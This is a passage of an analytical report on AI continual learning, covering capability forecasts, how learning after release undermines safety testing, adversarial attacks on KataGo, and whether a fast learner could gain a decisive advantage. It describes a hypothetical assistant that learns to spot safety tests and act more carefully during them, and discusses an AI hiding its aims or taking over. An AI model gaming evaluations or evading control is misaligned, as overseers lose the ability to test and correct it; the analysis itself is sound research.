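Whether learning after release raises r depends on what was limiting progress. It adds experience from use, which helps little if the developer already has more practice data than it can process, or is short of computers or good ideas. For example, AlphaGo Zero could generate as many games as it needed, so games against customers would hardly have helped it.

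In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argued in June 2026 that experience from use is now the scarce input. He notes that agents have improved more slowly at operating a computer than at coding, even though a program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from a website. He thinks this is because practice also has to be "grindable", meaning that a thousand copies can attempt the same task from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each have an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents that kept trying the same checkout.

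Developers can build imitation websites to train models, but they can't simulate an election or rerun a court case a thousand times to find out which argument won it. Meanwhile, Patel estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing to serve users, and he thinks it bizarre that the models learn nothing from this work.

His argument is good for elections, court cases and the bank's customers, but weaker for code. A developer can also use experience without updating a released model, by collecting a year of conversations, where customers allow it, and training the next version on them, though the lessons then come late. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes roughly this arrangement, in which notes give the model the information it needs now and gains in intelligence come with the next generation.

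Waiting does lower r when each lesson depends on the one before. Patel imagines an agent that works with someone for a week and gets a thumbs up, after which the developer distils what it learned into the weights. The agent can then take on slightly different work and learn things it could not have learned a week earlier. Weekly updates allow 52 such steps a year, while a release every 40 days, Anthropic's pace in 2026, allows nine. The number of steps matters more for becoming a good lawyer than for learning 700 pages of policy, which an agent can take in any order.

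More use also brings diminishing returns. In his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expects the first thousand copies of a consulting agent to learn a great deal and the next thousand to learn less. He doubts the millionth copy would see anything important that the others had missed.

Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* presents a less pessimistic view of endless experience. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Javed, his former student, hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. They have founded a company to build such agents. The two positions are compatible, because the millionth consultant may add little to what the others know about this year's tax law and still be useful when the law changes. But keeping up with such changes mostly depends on how soon a system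 learns about them.

### Growth with frozen weights

Successive AI models have improved quickly even though their weights stay fixed after release. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, its Capabilities Index. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

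METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled nearly eight times in 35 months, or about once every four and a half months.

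Epoch's index has risen roughly linearly since 2024, while METR's time horizon has kept doubling, so whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the measure. Hours are easier to understand than index points, but an eight-hour task isn't necessarily twice as hard as a four-hour one.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview doesn't establish whether growth sped up or slowed down after February. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. The figures are also for a 50% success rate. A bank could hardly use an agent that fails half the time, and horizons for higher success rates are shorter.

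A more important limit for this report's question is that METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, so a skilled person can start one without already knowing the workplace. The horizon therefore measures what a capable newcomer can do on the first day, but not how much they would improve over six months.

Still, none of these gains came from a released model changing its own weights through use, so it was wrong to say that AI could not make great progress on tasks of this kind without continual learning. Patel made a narrower claim in June 2025, when he told readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, because models could do many separate tasks but could not build up the context that a job requires.

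By December 2025, he thought models were becoming more impressive at the rate optimists had predicted, but more useful only at the slower rate sceptics had predicted. He pointed out that office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower. The gap was probably closer to three orders of magnitude, since OpenAI alone was taking in over $20 billion a year by then, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026).

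The gap has narrowed since. In August 2026, Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's at over $40 billion. Patel had expected hundreds of billions by 2030. Frozen models are therefore becoming useful faster than he expected, though the two companies' combined $105 billion is only about 0.5% of $20 trillion in wages.

Greenblatt's explanation for this, in his reply to the June 2025 essay, was that in most useful work agents were failing for reasons other than an inability to learn on the job. They were often confused, and in software they could not match what a person could do in three hours. Newer models have overcome much of this weakness. As models improve further, what an agent doesn't know about its workplace should account for more of its remaining failures, much as it does for a clever new recruit.

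### Models that help build their successors

A frozen model can also raise r by helping its developer build the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

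Neither percentage is a measure of speed. If agents save a share s of the time a project takes, the project goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

Suppose writing code used to take 40% of a project's time, and agents now do 80% of that work instantly. They save 32% of the project's time, so it goes about 1.5 times as fast. To make it go 10 times as fast, they would have to save 90% of the total time, which includes waiting for experiments to finish. Most of the acceleration would therefore come late, when very little is left for people to do.

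Outside checks suggest that AI research still depends partly on human judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they fit OpenAI's account of its own system. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes that system as a research intern that does well-defined tasks while people set the priorities.

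Better research assistants could produce better models, which would be better assistants still. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the speed of this loop as a rough formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the first new version takes six months, and each version adds enough optimisation power to double the speed of research. If recalcitrance rises so that each version needs three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 6 × 3 / 2 = 9 months and the third 13.5, so progress slows down even though AI is helping more and more. If each needs only 1.5 times as much, the second takes 4.5 months and the third 3.4, and an infinite series of versions would take only 24 months in total. In reality, chips and electricity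 would run short long before that, but capabilities could rise very sharply first.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The best score on Epoch's index rose at about the same rate up to September 2026, even as AI took on more of the work and companies spent far more on computing. This steady rate shows no runaway and suggests that recalcitrance has been rising too. It is weak evidence about the near future, though, since Claude's share of Anthropic's research was under 1% as recently as February.

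This loop does not require any model to learn after release, and developers might use it to find a method that lets models do so. Greenblatt expects AI systems to automate AI research fully before they match the best people at learning on the job. Kokotajlo forecasts on-the-job learning for the end of 2028, earlier than Patel does, mainly because he thinks automated research would compress years of work into months. He expects that a discovery otherwise due around 2032 would arrive soon after the automation. Patel doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn could make the discovery.

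### Forecasts and the record in December 2026

Transformer reports two of the more confident predictions, both from Anthropic. Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning was probably "not as difficult as it seems", and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026.

| Who | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person does | Not due |
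| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Even odds of the same by the end of 2028 | Not due |
| Amodei, August 2025 | Easier than it seems | No date given |
| Patel, December 2025 | A first product called continual learning in 2026, human level 5 to 10 years later | Frequent updates in narrow products such as Cursor's |
| Douglas | Solved in a satisfying way in 2026 | Apparently missed |
| Patel, June 2026 | Learning from use might be the main source of improvement by the end of 2027 | Not due |

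The large general models still reach users as fixed versions, so Douglas's forecast looks wrong if a solution has to change the weights. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU Center for Data Science, November 2026) still presented a system that keeps learning after training as a research result. The system is a world model that predicts the effects of a robot's actions and adjusts during planning when its predictions don't match what happens. *Scaling up Continual Learning* (Malde, 2026) describes problems that arise when developers try self-distillation on real work. In long tasks with many tool calls, the student model drifts from the path its teacher would have taken, and hints meant only for the teacher leak into the student's answers.

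If notes count, Douglas has more of a case, but not a strong one. The best system in Asawa and colleagues' tests achieved only a quarter of the possible gain from experience. Those tests used models from the spring, and newer models may do better.

Amodei's later position, that in-context learning may make continual learning unnecessary, avoids the problem. But *In-context learning presupposes context engineering* argues that a context helps only when something has already found the right material and put it there. At the bank, this means choosing which of a year's notes to load before the agent has read the customer's complaint.

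Patel takes seriously the idea of putting an employee's first six months into the context, but he has another doubt. Amodei told him that models can get worse when given longer contexts than they were trained on. Patel sees this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

In a related forecast, Lambert thinks companies need only keep scaling their current systems, in which software supplies the model with searches, files and notes. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more modest claim in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thinks memory, adapters and occasional fine-tuning could teach a model the editorial preferences that Patel complains it never learns, but he doesn't expect these methods to change the model radically.

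The strongest support for Lambert is that Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when its earlier reasoning stayed in the context. The evidence against him comes from much smaller models. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a gain from rewriting the instructions mostly vanished when the task changed, while self-distillation into the weights preserved earlier skills. A frontier model might manage its instructions better, and Lambert gave no deadline, so the evidence so far neither confirms nor refutes his prediction.

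Patel's own forecasts have become much more optimistic about timing. In December 2025, he expected human-level learning to take another five to ten years after a first product. Six months later, he described a world at the end of 2027 in which models improve mainly through use. He presented this as a possibility rather than a firm prediction, and it requires less than full human ability.

Others argue that even if a discovery is missing, it might not take long to make. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that methods for learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly told Transformer's readers that the field was three to five big papers away. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks on the way to today's models: multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer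 in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length in 2024. The gaps are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, so needing one more landmark doesn't mean AGI is far away. However, steps look larger when they are recent, and a list made in 2050 might leave some of these out.

### Byrnes on a sudden jump

Patel and Kokotajlo expect learning after release to work clumsily at first and then improve. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects almost no warning before superintelligence. He predicts that language models will never reach it, and that a different, brain-like learning method will reach it very soon after first looking promising.

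Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he describes as about 100 million similar units running one general learning method. People used the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets, although it did not evolve for any of them. A person can learn to control a new kind of robot within hours, without a research project first. Byrnes thinks researchers could discover this learning method, and that it may be fairly simple.

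He guesses that a system using it could be trained and run at human level on about one gaming graphics card, and that training it from scratch to adult ability would take a couple of weeks. Getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, spread over two years at most. The whole change might even happen within a single training run. He expects AGI in perhaps 5 to 25 years.

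The jump would be so abrupt because a learner that works everything out for itself looks hopeless for a long time. It can't impress anyone until it reaches human understanding, and by then it has a method that can take it further. AlphaGo Zero fits this pattern, since the same training program took it from a beginner's play to beyond Lee Sedol's level. Language models, by contrast, became useful early by imitating human writing, but Byrnes thinks imitation can't take them far beyond what people already know.

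Byrnes expects low recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard it is to make a system more intelligent, between the first impressive result and superintelligence. He therefore thinks ordinary human effort would be enough to cross that gap quickly, even without AI doing AI research.

One objection is that somebody would have found such a powerful method by now if it existed, given the money at stake. Byrnes answers that mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize, and that suitcases went without wheels for a surprisingly long time. These examples show that valuable ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, but they don't make it likely that this method exists in the simple form he expects.

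Another reply is that the first version of a technology is usually poor. Patel compares continual learning to in-context learning, which developers are still improving years after GPT-3. Byrnes answers that progress would be slow only if some bottleneck took a long time to remove, and he can't think of one that would let a brain-like system do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence.

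Slow feedback could limit how fast such a system learns. A brain-like learner would need few examples, but if a customer complaint takes three weeks to arrive, more computing won't bring it sooner. AlphaGo Zero had no such delay. Byrnes partly answers this by defining superintelligence as an ability to work things out rather than a store of finished knowledge. He imagines a system that knows nothing about cryptocurrency but surpasses every human expert after a day of reading and experimenting. That seems plausible for subjects with good books and fast experiments, but learning what a particular bank's customers complain about would take longer, however clever the system was.

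Greenblatt's estimates partly support Byrnes. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected developers to soon use 10²⁷ for a training run, more than 3,000 times as many. If developers built AI that could learn from as few examples and with as little computing as people do, existing data centres could produce something vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt infers that AI will probably fall short of people on one of the two, at least at first, whereas Byrnes expects it to match them on both.

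Trends in language models can't settle this, because Byrnes is predicting a different kind of system. He also expects that system to look unimpressive until shortly before it takes off, so the absence of warning signs fits his forecast and the ordinary one equally well and isn't evidence for either.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

Any learning after release, sudden or gradual, makes the tests that developers and governments run beforehand less reliable. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then updates its weights from users' reactions for six months. It learns attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It also refuses less often, because users who object to a refusal usually have honest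 intentions and are happier when it gives in. It may also learn to recognise safety tests by their style and behave more carefully during them.

The assistant can forget its safety training even if nobody attacks it, just as it can forget a deadline for card complaints. When it learns something new, it changes the same weights that were shaped by its training to refuse dangerous requests.

The analysis treats a test of a frozen model as valid until the developer releases another version, but the test can become outdated sooner if the model is part of an agent with memory. In the banking study by Tablan and colleagues, another model's notes more than quadrupled Mistral Large's success rate, so a test without the notes would have found less than a quarter of the success rate the system could reach. Notes could also weaken a safeguard, for example by recording that customers who claim to be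 bank staff need no identity check. The bank could delete such a note, but only if somebody noticed it.

Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* proposes monthly or quarterly inspections instead of one big test before release. How well that works depends on how often updates do harm. If each weekly update has a 1% chance of breaking a safeguard, the chance of at least one break is about 4% over four weeks (1 − 0.99⁴) and about 12% over a 13-week quarter. With quarterly inspections, a fault could remain for up to three months and affect every customer who uses the shared weights.

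The Oxford analysis suggests retesting the model whenever it has changed by a certain amount from the version that passed. It also proposes keeping logs of what the model learned and using separate components for safety behaviour and for learning. Inspectors might also monitor the internal mechanisms behind a refusal, though nobody yet has reliable tools for following these mechanisms as the weights change. With frequent testing, a model that learns from the test conversations may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

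Researchers who work on learning have made the same complaint about their own methods. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi as saying at Davos in January 2026 that students learn to treat mixing training and testing as "almost a sin". The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) says that much of the training that makes models behave well also assumes a single fixed model.

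Learning after release would make pre-release tests less informative, and competition may also shorten them. Patel points out that Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it to the public only in June. If models learned mainly from use, the company would have lost four months of experience by waiting, and a rival with a worse model could catch up by releasing earlier.

Legal rules face a similar difficulty. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Wilf-Townsend (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 regulate models based partly on how much computing went into training them. This measure works poorly for a model that gains dangerous abilities after that training, for instance in a university laboratory. If every user's copy learns separately, there could be as many models to regulate as there are users.

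Deciding who is liable for harm would also be harder. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that successfully trains a model not to discriminate by race, and a software company that adapts it for insurance. An insurance agent then uses it for months and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but could not have foreseen it, while the developer understands such changes but no longer controls them. Rules that apply to AI companies instead of models would not fully solve this, because much of the change happens after the company has done its work. Regulators could monitor every copy continuously, but they would then see much of what its users do.

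Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that continual learning may never arrive or amount to little more than better memory. But better memory would be enough to cause some of these problems. If the bank's agent writes itself a note that leads it to reject valid complaints, the developer can show that its model passed every test, and the bank can show that no employee wrote the note.

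## Whether a faster learner would gain a decisive advantage

Winning a market or a battle achieves less than it may seem. A bank whose agent wins over every customer in a city still has to obey the law, and an army that loses a battle can retreat, rearm and look for allies.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, quotes Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one when its lead in technology and other things is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition requires only the ability to dominate, so a company might have such an advantage and never use it. The lead must also be enough to overcome all opponents combined, including those that join forces because someone is pulling ahead.

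For years, people have played games against machines that outplay them. The results give some evidence about the version of the claim in which an AI system acts for itself.

### How a bad Go player beat KataGo

KataGo plays Go far better than any person, and in 2022 it was the strongest Go program that anyone could download. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to play against KataGo, and the new program won 97% of the games.

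The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play the copy repeatedly. A Go program normally looks ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, though it never had access to the network's weights. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

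The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

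One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its trick without a computer. Playing on a public server, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. A professional given that handicap would beat practically any human or machine opponent.

KataGo's defeats are a very clear case of high starting skill losing to an opponent that adapts. KataGo looked ahead within each game but carried nothing over to the next, so repeated losses did not lower its estimate of its chances of winning.

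However, people deserve less credit than the result suggests. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. A learning program found it, and then a person copied the program's strategy. Finding such weaknesses may also get easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which a game-playing agent blunders and doesn't require training an adversary first.

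### What happens when the program adapts too

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with these rings to start 0.08% of the program's practice games. An updated network then won all 50 games in one test against the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, the adversary won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

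Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program on a different kind of network, in case KataGo's network design was causing the weakness.

| Defence | Games lost to the original attack | Games lost to a newly trained attack |
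|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | None | Up to 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent at most | Up to 90% |
| Different network design | 2.5% | 78% |

(The defenders did not all have the same amount of time to think, so the rows are only roughly comparable.)

The nine rounds did help when the program could examine more positions per move. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

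Each defended program was frozen again by the time the new attacker trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender while attackers are still learning. One of their figures supports this, since finding attacks over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. If an attacker needed 18 days to find a trick and the defender needed one day to learn an answer, the attacker would have a working trick on only one day in 19, or about 5% of the time. Against a frozen program, the same trick would keep working indefinitely.

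The example assumes that the defender notices its first loss immediately and that its response creates no new weakness. Still, it shows that adapting limits how long an opponent can use each of a system's weaknesses, though it doesn't remove them all.

The same is true of fraud at the bank. If one false story in a thousand gets a refund from the agent, a fraudster who tries a thousand different stories has a 63% chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). He can then use it at every branch until somebody notices. Shared notes could carry a warning to every branch that afternoon, but the fraudster might also use them to teach the agents something false.

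### AlphaStar and its eleven agents

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, winning all five games against each. MaNa beat AlphaStar in a live game the next month.

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that MaNa found a way to exploit AlphaStar's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy, MaNa kept using a flying transport, and AlphaStar chased it with three units that cannot shoot at flying targets, when it could have built a single unit to destroy the transport.

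Korzekwa suspects that MaNa won because of differences between versions of the machine, rather than because he had learned how to beat it. The version that lost had only half as much training as the ones that won. It also had to move a camera around the map as a person does, while the earlier versions could see the whole map at once.

The earlier versions of AlphaStar also acted faster than professionals do. In every game they won against MaNa, they reached almost 500 actions a minute or more during combat, whereas professionals usually peak at 200 to 350. Their ten wins are therefore weaker evidence about strategy than they first appeared, and they provide almost no evidence about learning.

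The two professionals also faced a different agent in each of their eleven games, so they could not study an opponent in one game and use what they had learned in the next. A hundred games against one agent over a month would have been a much better test of whether people adapt faster.

DeepMind prepared AlphaStar for opponents who look for weaknesses by training it in a league of many agents. The league kept frozen copies of earlier competitors while new ones branched off from them (DeepMind, 2019). DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a later version in which some agents' only task was to expose the main agent's flaws. That version ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server.

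AlphaStar played anonymously, so opponents would have found it hard to recognise and study. MaNa said afterwards that he could still spot some of its weaknesses. A training league can expose many flaws before release, but it stops doing so when training ends.

### A contest without rematches

Whether a faster learner would gain a decisive advantage depends on how many rounds people have before the outcome becomes irreversible. A Go player who loses to KataGo can play again, but people who lose a struggle for control might not get another chance.

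In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that a brain-like AI system would gain the opportunity to kill everyone and run the world by itself. A common objection is that such a system would destroy itself by doing so, because nobody would be left to run the power grid and the chip factories. Byrnes thinks AI systems could rebuild what they needed after very little preparation, especially if the world already had enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them at human level.

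That number depends on his guess that one such system could run on a single gaming graphics card. If each system needed a rack of specialised processors and a steady supply of spare parts, it would depend on people for years. During that time, it would have to hide its aims or defeat every attempt to stop it.

The KataGo case also suggests that people would not themselves have to learn as fast as the system, because they could use another fast learner to look for its weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues did. This only works if they have an AI system of comparable ability that does what they want. Having many capable systems would not help if they all came from one developer and shared a hidden aim.

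### Do institutions set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that how fast a model learns has little to do with how fast AI changes the world. A new method has to become a useful product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work before most of the benefit appears. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors, for example, gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around the motors, which took decades.

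Real-world experience is also slow to collect. A robotaxi company, for example, can add cars only as the earlier ones prove safe. The bank's agent might master disputed payments in a week, but the auditors might still take a year to let it handle large ones.

Economists who see AI as a normal technology expect people to do the work of fitting AI to each new job, while many AI researchers expect AI to do it. Byrnes replies that nobody will have to do it, because a brain-like AI could work out each new job for itself, as people do.

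This answers only part of the argument, because a brilliant newcomer who can learn medicine without a research project still needs a licence, a hospital that will hire her and patients who trust her.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weakest where the usual limits on adoption don't apply. An AI system acting against its developer would ignore licensing rules, a state at war may skip most of its usual checks, and a company can use a model in its own research without waiting for customers to change their habits. Judging by AI companies' revenue growth, adoption has also been faster than the comparison with electric motors suggests.

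Physical limits are harder to avoid. Sytsma estimates that a semiconductor plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. Better planning might shorten this, but concrete would still need time to set and machines would still have to be delivered. Even if a system learned to design a better chip in an afternoon, manufacturing it in large numbers would take much longer.

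### What a four-month lead is worth

A company competing with other companies faces the same physical limits as they do, so a lead in skill could matter more. Suppose the leader's skill, on some measure, doubles every d months, and a rival reaches each level L months later. In month t, the ratio between them is

2^(t/d) / 2^((t − L)/d) = 2^(L/d)

If skill on some measure doubles every four months, a developer with a four-month lead is twice as good as its rival on that measure. If skill starts doubling every month and the lead is still four months, the leader is 16 times as good.

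Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that gradual, continuous progress could still produce a decisive advantage, and the formula shows how. If progress is ten times faster, a four-month lead is equivalent to a 40-month lead at the old pace. A country with weapons more than three years ahead of its enemy's has a serious advantage.

But the lag may shrink. Part of it is the time the rival needs to repeat the leader's research, and the rival can use AI for that too.

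| Doubling time | Ratio if the lag stays at four months | Ratio if the lag shrinks in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 2 |
| 2 months | 4 | 2 |
| 1 month | 16 | 2 |

The truth could lie in between. If the leader's progress becomes four times as fast and the rival repeats each advance only twice as fast as before, the lag falls to two months and the ratio is 2^(2/1) = 4. A lag caused by waiting for a data centre would hardly shrink.

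The two may also improve at different rates. If the leader doubles every d₁ months and the rival every d₂ months, then after t months

ratio = starting ratio × 2^(t/d₁ − t/d₂)

Small differences in growth rate matter more over time than the size of the original lead. Suppose the leader starts twice as good as its rival and has more users, whose experience lets it double its ability every four months while the rival needs five. After five years, the leader is 16 times as good. If the rival can instead copy enough from the leader to double every three months, it catches up in a year.

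These ratios compare the models' skills and don't measure their owners' power. On METR's time horizon, a ratio of 16 means that one model can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, while the other can complete one-hour tasks. That doesn't give the first model's owner 16 times as many soldiers, factories or votes. On Epoch's index, which has risen by about 15 points a year, the same four-month lead is five points.

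The value of a lead depends on which tasks the better model can do that the other can't. If both models can settle disputed payments perfectly, a bank gains nothing from using one that is 16 times better. But a 10% lead might be decisive if only the better model can break into the other side's military computers.

### How rivals catch up

So far, the companies with the best models have not kept their leads for long. The record on ARC-AGI-3, for example, changed hands between Anthropic and OpenAI three times from March to September 2026. This is only one test, and the timing of releases explains some of the changes, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lead helps a company get further ahead.

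Models with published weights have also stayed close to the best models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the leading models on its index by an average of about three months. At a doubling time of four and a half months, a three-month lag is a ratio of about 1.6. The estimate is now more than a year old, and it may understate the lag if developers of open models prepare them specially for well-known tests.

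A developer can also have a lead that public results don't show. The day before Anthropic released Mythos, a rival that matched the best public model would still have been behind the model Anthropic's researchers had been using for about four months.

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer puts a huge number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The follower gets much of the result of the leader's trial and error while spending less, but it can learn only what it can infer from the answers. It also needs access to the leader's model, which the leader could deny by keeping its best model for internal use.

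A leader that hides its model gives up what it could learn from customers' use of it. Patel's picture of an AI that learns every job in the world requires copies of it at work everywhere, where rivals can query them. Automated research avoids this conflict because it can take place entirely inside the company, so it is a likelier source of a lasting lead.

A rival might also steal the weights, and with them everything the model had learned by then, including from customers.

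The thief would still lack the leader's staff, data and computers. If the leader's AI then doubled in skill every month and the thief could not improve the copy, the copy would be half as good as the leader's version after one month and a sixteenth as good after four. Theft removes a lead but does not change how fast each side improves, so it would do lasting damage to the leader only if the thief could also keep up afterwards, as a large state with its own data centres might.

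### When early leads last

Sytsma's model for RAND combines these pressures. It has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and he uses it to study when an early lead in AI becomes a decisive economic advantage. He defines this as a lead that reinforces itself until no policy the follower adopts can restore the balance.

In the simplest case, the model follows two gaps between the blocs. One is in the quality of their AI and the other in how widely they use it:

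change in quality gap per year = a × quality gap + b × use gap

change in use gap per year = c × quality gap + e × use gap

The gaps are logarithms of ratios, and the letters here replace Sytsma's Greek ones. Normally a and e are negative, because rivals copy and markets fill up. With a at −0.14, the quality gap would halve in five years if nothing else affected it. The leader's rate of learning from use is b, and c is how much improving the AI widens its use.

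Even when a and e are both negative, the lead grows if

b × c > a × e

In one of Sytsma's examples, a and e are −0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. The lead fades because b × c (0.005) is smaller than a × e (0.0625). In another, a and e are −0.2 and b and c are 0.9. Here b × c (0.81) is larger than a × e (0.04), so the lead grows even though rivals copy quickly. If both gaps start at 1, each initially grows by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 a year. So learning from users can make a lead permanent if the effect is strong enough, even if no AI improves itself.

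A shortage of chips helps the follower at first, because it stops the leader from using its AI as widely as it would like. But the leader is richer and can spend more on chips, so the shortage may then hold back only the follower.

Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times over 20 years, with random values for most of the inputs. These are the results for head starts of different lengths when investment responds quickly:

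| Head start | The lead fades | The lead grows, but to less than 100 times the income | The leader reaches 100 times the follower's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

The length of the head start hardly affects whether the lead fades, but it does affect how large a growing lead becomes. In the middle group, the leader's income is only about 30% higher on average after 20 years.

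The large share of extreme outcomes comes mostly from the range Sytsma chose for a, so these percentages are not real-world probabilities, and he doesn't present them as forecasts. He drew a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in five out of eight draws. A positive a means that better AI directly speeds up the leader's further progress relative to the follower's. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive a. Sytsma acknowledges that the upper end of the range has no historical precedent.

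The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labour and that its owners stay in control of it. It leaves out alliances and the possibility that the follower copies faster as the gap widens. Sytsma says that with faster copying, the lead would become very large but stay finite instead of growing without limit.

Sytsma took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, went back to the point where the leader had five times the follower's income, and had the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and slow the leader's research. With a moderate effort, the follower avoided the hundredfold gap in 67.5% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6.2% of the runs with it. Acting earlier worked better. If these results are roughly right, rivals that wait for proof of self-reinforcing progress may act too late to prevent such a gap.

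### How far premises 4 and 5 hold

For companies today, premise 4 is probably false. Rivals have caught up within months, and they would not obviously be stopped if the leader's model learned from its users, since they can easily query a widely used model and copy it. The premise would become plausible if AI sped up the leader's research much more than its rivals', the leader kept the results secret, and the rivals could not get enough chips. A company that had automated its research might meet all three conditions, perhaps with a government's help. Nobody has shown that any company is close to meeting them.

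An AI system acting for itself would need a bigger lead, because its developer may have other copies of it and other developers have their own systems. If progress is gradual, its opponents would probably have systems nearly as capable and would get several chances to find its weaknesses. Premise 4 is much more likely to hold for such a system if Byrnes is right about a sudden jump, or if people's other AI systems side with it.

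Premise 5 is the hardest to satisfy. Even a hundredfold lead in income would not by itself let a country rule the others, and Sytsma says explicitly that such an economic advantage doesn't imply the ability to compel anyone by force. A much poorer state with nuclear weapons can still threaten to use them. The leading country would need a specific capability, such as a way to disable those weapons before anyone could launch them, and would have to develop it without provoking an attack. An AI that learns very fast might manage this, but the fact that it quickly learns customer service, or even computer science, is poor evidence that it could.

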